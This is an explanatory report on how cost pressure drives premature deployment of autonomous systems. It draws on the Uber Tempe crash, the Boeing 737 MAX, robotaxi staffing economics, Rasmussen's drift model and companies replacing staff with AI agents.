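# Cost-savings pressure and the premature deployment of autonomous systems

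## What premature deployment means

Premature deployment is the use of a machine or software before its developer has tested it enough. Every new product raises the question of how much testing is enough, but the question matters most for autonomous systems, which act without a person's command at each step. Companies often build these systems to save money, for instance on drivers or training. The savings begin only when the system goes into use, so each month of testing costs the company money, and someone there has to decide whether to keep testing.

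On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was under the control of an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. The vehicle operator, who was supposed to watch the ADS and take over when it failed, was looking down towards her phone. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

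Seven months later, on October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Together the crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down without a pilot's command, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

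### Validation, residual risk and layers

Safety validation is the testing and analysis a developer does to gather evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes verification, which proves that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it does its job in the place where people will use it.

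Suppose a family with a two-year-old puts a fence around their swimming pool. The fence may meet every rule on height and still fail to keep the child out, because the child can climb a garden chair next to it. Measuring the fence against the rules is called verification, but the family would only discover the problem with the chair through validation, which means checking whether the fence keeps the child out.

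Corso and colleagues describe three validation tasks, and the family could attempt all of them. They could look for any way the child might reach the water, which engineers call falsification. They could ask which way is most likely (probably a guest who props the gate open). Or they could estimate how often the child would get through, given how often guests, chairs and broken latches turn up. At some point they stop checking and let the child play outside. The remaining chance of a serious accident is the residual risk.

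The probability of failure will not be zero. By the standard in the same survey, engineers consider a system safe when an adequate search has found no failure, or when the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. No test can determine what counts as adequate or acceptable, so people have to choose, and someone who profits from ending the search early may choose differently from someone who might get hurt.

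The fence, the alarm and the adult are safety layers, meaning independent human or technical safeguards, any of which can prevent an accident when another fails. Engineers like them because the chances of failure multiply. If, to use invented numbers, the gate fails one time in 100 when the child heads for the pool, the alarm fails one time in 50, and the adult is looking elsewhere one time in 10, all three fail together once in 50,000 attempts. Without the alarm, the other two fail together once in 1,000 attempts, which is fifty times worse, although nothing visible has changed. The multiplication holds only if the layers are independent. An adult who trusts the fence may look up less often, and if that adult now misses half of the child's attempts, the risk with all three layers is five times what the family thinks it is.

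The NTSB reasoned similarly about the Tempe crash. Its investigators expected an automated driving system under development to fail, so they concluded that the danger to the public depended on the other safeguards around it.

Two pilots flew the 737 MAX, so it was not an autonomous vehicle, even with MCAS, an automatic function that Boeing had added to deal with the handling effects of new, larger engines in certain flight conditions. The case is still informative because the pilots, like the operator in Tempe, had to notice within seconds that software acting on its own had gone wrong, and correct it. They were arguably worse placed than the operator, since most of them did not know that MCAS existed. The MAX had also passed an official examination of a kind that Arizona did not require for test cars. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted with some anger that both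 Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules.

### Four stages of exposure

The people at risk change as a system moves out of the laboratory. Simulation puts nobody in danger, and trials on a closed track keep the public out of danger. The next tests take place on public roads, with or without somebody on board who can intervene. In a limited release, only a limited number of customers can use the system, or they can use it only in certain places and conditions. A full release removes those limits.

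California's regulations require similar stages. Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operation are safe. The department can later restrict fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions, which in effect turns a full release back into a limited one.

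Simulation comes first because real-world tests can be too dangerous while a system is immature. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan, without putting the public at risk. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. At that rate, without human intervention, it would crash about 150 times in the 50,000 miles of a single Californian test phase. The tests also exposed previously unknown unsafe situations.

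A developer can move too soon into any of the three later stages. Limiting "deployment" to product launches would exclude the Tempe crash, which happened while Uber was still testing the car to gather experience. The woman crossing the road had not volunteered for a trial, and she was as exposed to the risk as any customer would have been.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a possible example of premature deployment in a service that still operates within limits. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, which had led California regulators to speak of an "imminent hazard". The incidents alone do not show whether Waymo moved onto freeways prematurely, because that depends on what it knew about construction zones beforehand. The 737 MAX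 is an example of premature deployment at full release. The FAA certified it in March 2017, and it was carrying passengers by May.

### Judging the decision

Deployment is premature when a developer puts a system into use without further testing that would have been worth its cost. This judgment counts the losses of everyone affected and is based on what the developer knew or could easily have learned at the time.

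Deployment now is premature if the expected losses that another month of testing would prevent, to anybody, exceed the cost of the testing plus the benefits people forgo while they wait, including any lives the new system would have saved. Suppose the month costs $10 million and postpones $20 million of savings, but has a one in twenty chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise cause a $1 billion accident. Testing would then prevent $50 million in expected losses, against $30 million for waiting, so the developer should keep testing. If the developer expected to pay only $300 million of that accident itself, it would count only $15 million in prevented losses and release the system. The definition therefore has to count everyone's losses, including those of people outside the company, such as the pedestrian hit by Uber's test car in Tempe.

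No formula determines what counts as "readily" in the definition, but some cases are clear. Boeing already had a simulator result in which one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Under this definition Boeing knew about the problem, even though the House committee acknowledged that the company had no duty to pass the result on.

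Uber could have found the fault by putting together what its own people had seen. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and its training covered the hazard. Yet the NTSB found that the automated driving system had no means of predicting that a pedestrian would do this. A fault that appears only after years of service, in a combination of events that no engineer had reason to test, would not make deployment premature. Most arguments after an accident will be about cases between these two, and hindsight makes nearly every fault look easy to have found.

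The definition sensibly allows for a developer that tests well and has an accident anyway, which is bound to happen with enough use. Waymo (2026) reported that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 94% below that of human drivers in the same areas, and estimated that this meant 47 fewer such crashes. The two figures imply about fifty crashes for the human drivers and about three for Waymo. None of those three would show by itself that Waymo had started too soon. A critic would have to point to something the company knew or a reasonable test it had skipped.

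A reckless deployment is premature even if nobody gets hurt. At the crash rate that Liu and colleagues measured, a team that sent Autoware.Universe on an unsupervised 100-mile public drive would have about a three in four chance of finishing without a crash. A crash-free drive would probably reassure the team, but it would still have been premature. The 737 MAX carried passengers for seventeen months before its first fatal crash, and Boeing's decision to release it was no better during those months than after the crash.

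Delaying a new technology can also kill people if the old one is more dangerous. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from the American research organisation RAND, reports results from a model built by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and are about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early start has saved an estimated 1.1 million lives and the late start 580,000. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long term, and in most it also did so in the near term.

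The result leans on the assumption that cars improve by driving, so that keeping them off the road also slows their progress. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and she placed the right answer somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her spouse was co-founder of a robotics company, Nuro; RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

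In 2017 this argument rested on a model, but there is now evidence from a working fleet. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gave Waymo's newer total as 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. Those are the company's own figures, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported similar evidence from an independent study, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At its mileage in June, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious crash every eight days. On that estimate, pausing the whole service for a month of extra tests would lead to nearly four more serious crashes, which should be counted in *D*. The pause would be a mistake unless the tests could be expected to prevent at least as much harm.

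This does not excuse every early release. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were already safer than human drivers when they went on sale, and conceded that there was no accepted method for establishing this. Human drivers' failings do not justify releasing a car that crashes 1,000 times as often as they do. Averages also describe only the roads where the data were collected. Analysts pointed out that Waymo's data came only from pre-mapped urban streets, Quartz (2026) reported, so a good record there is weak evidence of how its cars would handle roadworks on a freeway. The inequality has to be worked out again for each new use.

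### Three pressures

"Cost pressure" can refer to several things, including operating savings, the money that a finished system saves whoever runs it. A robotaxi, for example, has no driver to pay. For the 737 MAX, part of the saving was in pilot training. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* summarised the House committee's point that sparing pilots extra simulator sessions made the jet cheaper for airlines to operate and so encouraged orders. Delay postpones such savings, but an unfavourable test result can eliminate them if it means that pilots need the simulator sessions after all.

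Savings in development come from testing less or testing more cheaply. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two vehicle operators in each test car to one. A company that does this pays less in wages for every mile it tests, whatever its reasons for the change. It saves this money immediately, even if the product never reaches the market.

Fear of a rival differs from both kinds of saving because it depends on what another company is doing. Boeing's rival was Airbus, which was selling the A320neo. Airlines would still have liked a new 737 that needed no simulator time if Airbus had never built that aircraft. But even if testing had cost Boeing nothing, each extra month of it would have given Airbus another month to sell. A rule that made both companies wait would have eased the fear without changing either kind of saving.

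In practice, these pressures reinforce one another. The House committee traced Boeing's efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule to competition with the A320neo, so it is hard to tell from the MAX alone how much each pressure contributed.

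## Where the savings come from and how they press on safety work

In 2019 General Motors, whose subsidiary Cruise was developing driverless taxis, estimated that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, most of it for the driver. Removing the driver would lower the cost to about $1 a mile, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019).

Suppose the managers of a robotaxi company put that saving of $2 a mile into their business plan. The plan is for 1,000 cars, each covering 70,000 miles a year, a figure based on New York taxis that appears in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a paper on remote operators. If every mile carried a paying passenger, the company would save $140 million a year. Investors ask when the savings will start, so the managers name a date. Each month of testing after that date then looks like a loss of nearly $12 million, although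 the company has only missed out on money it hoped to receive.

Lyft planned to launch a robotaxi service in Miami by the end of 2021, and Uber expected to have autonomous cabs by 2024, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits*. Both had invested heavily because they hoped to cut their biggest cost, drivers' wages.

An engineer who wants another month now has to justify it against $12 million. She probably has no figure for the accident that the month might prevent, only a suspicion that the team has missed something. Her managers are being reasonable, since a month's delay does cost that much if the forecast saving is real. But if the saving turns out to be 20 cents a mile, the delay would have cost only about $1.2 million, and the company will have cut its testing short because of an inflated forecast.

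### What a driverless mile costs

Ride-hailing in the United States now costs more than $2 a mile, according to Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimates in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the driver accounts for over half the cost of a standard taxi service. So a driver costs very roughly $1 a mile.

A company that removes the driver has to buy a more expensive car. The IEA reports that Waymo's first commercial robotaxi had 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000. Waymo has since brought the cost down to about $70,000, and the Chinese company Baidu builds one for under $30,000. Goldman Sachs put depreciation, the value a car loses as it is driven, at about 35 cents a mile in 2025 and expects it to fall to 14 cents by 2035.

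The company also needs people to help the cars remotely. Goldman Sachs estimates six vehicles per human supervisor today and forecasts 26 in 2035. Waymo has far fewer people per car, at least in the role of remote assistant. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If a remote worker costs as much per hour as the driver did, the sums are as follows.

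| Vehicles per worker | Worker's cost per mile | Saving per mile after 35 cents for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an operator in a test car) | $1.00 | –$0.35 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| 6 (Goldman Sachs, today) | $0.17 | $0.48 |
| 26 (Goldman Sachs, 2035) | $0.04 | $0.61 |
| 43 (Waymo, remote assistants only) | $0.02 | $0.63 |

These figures are rough. An ordinary taxi also loses value, so subtracting the whole 35 cents slightly understates the robotaxi's savings. But Waymo's 3,000 cars are not all on the road at once, so each assistant has fewer than 43 to help.

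Nearly all of the labour saving comes from the first increases in the number of cars per worker. Going from one car per worker to two saves 50 cents a mile, while going from 26 to 43 saves less than two cents. The financial pressure is therefore strongest when a company is deciding whether to remove the last person in the car, who is able to brake. While that person is still there, the test car costs more to run than a taxi. A company with 26 cars per remote worker could double its remote staff for about four cents a mile, so thin staffing at that stage is hard to justify on cost.

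Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) found a similar pattern in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. They observed working services, interviewed 27 experts and counted the frontline jobs that remain without drivers. Costs were very sensitive to staffing when each worker supported few vehicles, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

The table leaves out the cleaners, mechanics, field crews and customer support staff that robotaxis still need. Kaplan and her colleagues estimated that a switch from taxis would cut frontline jobs by between 57% and 76%. If labour costs fell by the same proportion, the company would still spend 24 to 43 cents of each dollar a mile it once spent on the driver. After 35 cents for the car, it would save 22 to 41 cents a mile, and somewhat less in practice, because the study found that the remaining jobs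 pay better. At those savings, a month of delay would cost the imaginary company with 1,000 cars between $1.3 million and $2.4 million, compared with nearly $12 million in the original plan.

Kaplan and colleagues still found robotaxis cheaper to operate than traditional taxis. Annual mileage and utilisation, the share of its time that a car spends working, influenced the result most, because a parked robotaxi earns nothing to cover the cost of its sensors.

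Two other researchers, Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, raised the problem of supervision early on. The Drive reported their estimate that a robotaxi would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile. They allowed $211,662 a year for remote safety oversight but only $15,000 for the car, which they admitted was unrealistically low.

Estimates of today's costs vary widely, partly because they count different things. An earlier forecast by Goldman Sachs put the cost of driving a robotaxi at $3.13 a mile, but at $184 for 2024 with corporate overhead and research included. *Here at Last*, a Boston Consulting Group article (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), gives an initial cost of $5 to $10 per kilometre and a forecast of 80 cents in the United States by 2035. It also reports that most operators charge less than a ride costs them, and that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to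 break even. Waymo had 3,000 in February 2026. The large saving is therefore still mostly a forecast, and a company that expects to lose money until its fleet is five times as big has a reason to hurry into new cities.

### The driver's other work

Besides driving, a taxi driver wakes passengers who have fallen asleep and shuts the doors they leave open. *Shared Roadways* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026), a study that Lyft helped to fund, lists these among the jobs that robotaxi companies found their cars could not do. More importantly, the driver notices when something is wrong. The driver's wage pays for all of this, but a company can easily list it in a business plan as the cost of steering and braking. A company that follows such a plan removes a safety layer without anyone having decided that it was unnecessary.

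Remote assistants only partly replace a person in the driving seat. Waymo's assistants respond when a car requests help, rather than watching it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. This works if the car detects that it has a problem. If it misreads the road without detecting the error, it sends no request and the assistant has no chance to correct it, whereas a person in the driving seat might have looked up and braked.

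Sharing remote operators between cars saves money because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall, who assumed that each car would need help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each instance would take five minutes. On those assumptions, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States.

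The same assumption implies that a fleet of 3,000 cars would keep less than one assistant busy. Waymo has about 70 on duty. Its cars may ask for help much more often than Goodall assumed, or the company may keep spare staff for difficult moments, but outsiders cannot tell which. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven American companies he asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

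During a mass power cut in San Francisco, human drivers treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Truslow and Higgins report that the robotaxis first had to confirm with remote assistants that the lights were out, and that their requests overwhelmed the assistants. If 500 cars requested help at once, with 70 assistants on duty and each request taking five minutes, the last cars would wait 35 minutes, quite possibly in the middle of a junction that an ambulance needs to cross.

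A company can hire enough operators for such moments, but it would lose some of its savings. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* calculates how many operators a fleet would need if requests came in groups. Even with requests arriving 500 at a time, a fleet of 1,000 cars needed at most one operator per car, and possibly far fewer. A small fleet staffed for the worst case might save very little.

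Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated remotely driven lorries in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*. They found that a company could cut its labour cost by at least 40% without any vehicle having to wait for a driver, and by up to 60% if it accepted small delays. Those delays are a nuisance for a lorry in a depot, but a manager who gets used to the larger saving may apply the same staffing on roads where waiting is dangerous.

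Remote help can also introduce mistakes. The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car and the assistant were therefore not independent safeguards in this case.

### When AI agents replaced staff

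Ordinary companies make similar forecasts when they replace staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its customer-service assistant could do the work of 700 full-time human agents. Gizmodo reported that, by Klarna's account, the assistant was handling two-thirds of customer conversations within a month. It also reported that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024, through what chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski called natural attrition. Klarna had also stopped hiring for more than a year.

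At first Klarna seemed to have done this carefully. According to its investor Sequoia Capital, the company gave the assistant clear instructions and good documentation, much as it would train a new employee, and got better results than from its human-only system. Fisher (2025) reported in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* that by May 2025 Siemiatkowski had changed his mind. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. The number of conversations an assistant handles goes up whether or not it solves customers' problems, so a company that watches mainly cost and volume can miss a fall in quality for some time.

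Klarna partly reversed course. It began recruiting people again and promised customers that they could always reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing a group of remote workers who log in when they choose, and hoped this group would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union called this an "outright lie", according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. Its members said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. Within weeks the bank admitted an error and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the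 bank or leave. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* repeats the claim that the bot had saved 2,000 calls a week. Forty-five people working 37.5 hours each work almost 1,700 hours a week in total, so 2,000 calls would fill that time only if each lasted about 50 minutes. Unless the bank had other reasons for choosing 45, somebody could have found the problem by doing this arithmetic.

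Disappointing returns are common, though reversals may be rarer. Fortune (2025) cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the expected return. Companies may keep many of the others, since a project can miss its target and still be worth having. But on these figures, a manager who treats a forecast saving as guaranteed is usually wrong.

The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai has reached break-even per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, meaning that a car's income covers its costs, according to the University of St. Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026). This is good evidence that the saving can be real, but not much evidence about the quality of the rides. The best evidence on quality is Waymo's crash record, and Waymo is still far below the fleet size at which Hagenmaier and colleagues expect an operator to break even.

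Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank could recover because their customers survived and could complain, and because their former staff, or people like them, were available to hire. They also learned of their mistakes quickly, whereas a company that removes a safeguard against a rare accident may save money every day for years before it learns whether the safeguard mattered.

### Drift towards the boundary

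In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) tried to explain how organisations full of sensible people have serious accidents. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, staff are overloaded if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

Managers change the work to avoid bankruptcy and staff change it to avoid exhaustion, and both kinds of change bring it closer to accidents. People also keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Variations that save money or effort are likely to stick. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them going.

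People feel cost and effort every day, but they can rarely see the third edge, especially if there are several safety layers. In the family with the swimming pool, one parent gets tired of fiddling with the latch and starts leaving the gate open because the alarm is on. The other, tired of false alarms, has switched the alarm off because the gate is always shut. Each has saved a little trouble and seen nothing go wrong, but now only a watching adult keeps the child from the water. Rasmussen concluded that under cost pressure such defences are likely to decay systematically, and that how close one person is to an accident depends on which precautions other people have dropped.

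Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. The operator had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and its managers were pressing to save time. People in each department were economising within their own area, and none could see the whole operation. One person's mistake then set off the disaster, but he thought that without it, another mistake would probably have done so later.

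A robotaxi company could drift in the same way. Suppose it moves from 20 cars per remote worker to 22. By the rough sums above, it saves less than half a cent a mile, but over 70 million miles that is more than $300,000 a year, which some manager will want. If nothing goes wrong, 22 becomes normal and 24 looks reasonable. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because people tend to use them up. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. For the robotaxi company, that might mean recording how long cars wait for help in the worst hour of the year, since the average wait will nearly always look fine.

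Rasmussen's model explains accidents almost too easily, because an investigator can usually find some cost-cutting after a crash. A fair test therefore has to begin before the crash. If Rasmussen was right, companies under heavier cost pressure should show more skipped inspections, more overtime and thinner staffing than similar companies with money to spare. Evidence that safeguards decayed just as fast in the richer companies, or held up in those under pressure, would count against the model. A finding that most accidents come from faults present on the first day of service would also count against it, because those accidents would not require any drift. MCAS relied on a single sensor from the start, so for the 737 MAX the model could at best describe what happened inside Boeing while engineers were designing the aircraft.

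Rasmussen's evidence does not provide this test, because he drew on court reports from famous disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and did not compare them with plants that faced the same pressure and had no accident. Chernobyl is also an odd example of what he called "an aggressive, competitive environment", because a Soviet power station had no competitors. Its managers may have been under other kinds of pressure, but then the model has to cover more than cost.

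Waymo's record seems to point the other way. Truslow and Higgins report that it reduced crashes with serious injuries by 90% over 127 million miles, and the company's later figures put the reduction at 94%. Waymo expanded quickly during that time and, by its own figures, its record improved, so learning can evidently outpace drift, at least for a while. A defender of Rasmussen would reply that crashes are a late sign of decay, and that we should look instead at how often the cars need help and how long they wait for it. The companies have so far declined to publish how often the cars need help.

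## How Uber's test programme removed safety layers before the Tempe crash

When Uber began testing in Tempe, each car carried two people. By March 2018 each carried one, and in the crash the operator was the only safeguard left once the software had misread the road. The NTSB's twenty-month investigation produced fairly clear evidence of how Uber lost the other safeguards, but much less evidence of why. Most of the evidence that Uber was in a hurry comes from journalists.

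### The last 5.6 seconds

The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Elaine Herzberg, 49, about 350 feet ahead. She was pushing her bicycle across the road from the central median, away from any crosswalk. After the radar first detected her, the software classified her mainly by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

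| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
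| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and a goal typical of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the recorded positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Anyone watching Herzberg for three seconds would have seen her walking towards the car's lane. The sensors picked up the same movement, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

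Uber's software could have predicted Elaine Herzberg's path from her walking speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to predict that pedestrians would cross the road anywhere except near a crosswalk.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. Three-tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. To avoid her, the car would have had to brake harder than 0.71 g (71% of gravitational acceleration), the most Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

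When the one-second delay ended, the software still could not prevent the crash within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked after the impact.

In addition to the one-second wait, Uber limited how quickly the car's braking could build up. Judging by the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even if the car had braked immediately and without Uber's limit, it might still have hit her, but slowly. With the limit, by a rough calculation, braking immediately would have reduced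 the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

### The safeguards around the software

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. It had some reason to worry. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document to the investigation, counts 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say how many of these followed needless braking, but a car that stops for no reason is easy to rear-end. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable, but a car that suppresses its own braking in an emergency needs another system or a person to brake.

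The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a system that warned the driver of a collision ahead, including with pedestrians and cyclists, and braked if the driver did not react. Uber set up its cars so that City Safety switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Both Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for this. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritise one command over the other if both systems tried to brake.

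City Safety would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with the system on and no reaction from the driver, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 simulations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It also rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car that night. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

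The technical problems were real, but Uber had solved them by December 2018. It changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority in which situations. The NTSB did not report what these changes cost, or whether anyone at Uber had suggested them before the crash.

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars in September and October 2017. Until then, one person had watched the road from the driver's seat while another, the "event tagger", sat alongside and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet so the driver could make these notes with one or two taps. Uber told the NTSB that having one operator per car was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles, and that the tablet had made the work simple enough for one person.

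The NTSB agreed that the tablet was simpler to use, but pointed out that one person now had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to do it. Keeping the tagger might not have prevented the crash, since taggers spent part of their time looking at a laptop. But a second person might well have looked up, and an operator would find it harder to watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague who knew it was forbidden. Uber encouraged operators to report each other for breaking the rules, but this was difficult once they worked alone.

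Video showed that the operator in Tempe looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. If a second person had looked away just as often, and at unrelated moments, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time.

A camera in every car faced the operator, so Uber could check for phone use, but the company told investigators that it spot-checked the video infrequently, usually after a report of wrongdoing. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If she was in the habit of watching her phone, a random check of a few of those trips might have revealed it.

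Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Each decision to remove a safeguard looked more reasonable if the others were still in place. The engineers who suppressed automatic braking were relying on an alert operator, while someone else at Uber was removing the second operator from the car.

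A former engineer told Business Insider that one team would not know that another had disabled a feature. This is close to what Rasmussen described in the Zeebrugge accident.

Days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber's senior executives to warn them about the frequency of accidents, as Sherman (2018) reported in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote, according to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. The NTSB lists only two incidents in which an Uber car hit something. Miller was therefore either counting smaller bumps or including crashes that other drivers caused, which makes his email better evidence of his concern than of how often the cars crashed.

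### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. The NTSB reviewed evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People in this research were worse at detecting failures when the failures were rare. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the remaining failures, at least until the machine no longer needs supervision.

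Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told the Senate that drivers are poor at monitoring automation and at staying alert while doing nothing (Sumwalt 2019, in *Highly Automated Vehicles*). The board had already found that drivers had relied too heavily on automation in two crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, in Williston, Florida, and Culver City, California.

Uber's cars failed often by the standards of the industry. In March 2018 the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between occasions when the operator had to take over. On the Tempe route, 13 miles is a little more than one lap, and a lap took about 24 minutes. In the final 39 minutes on public roads, the system disengaged once, 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator took control within three seconds. Even a car much too unreliable to carry passengers can evidently leave its operator with nothing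 to do for long stretches.

The operator was streaming a television programme, which one might call misconduct rather than complacency. She had placed the phone in the centre console before she set off, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. The NTSB called this deliberate, but also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

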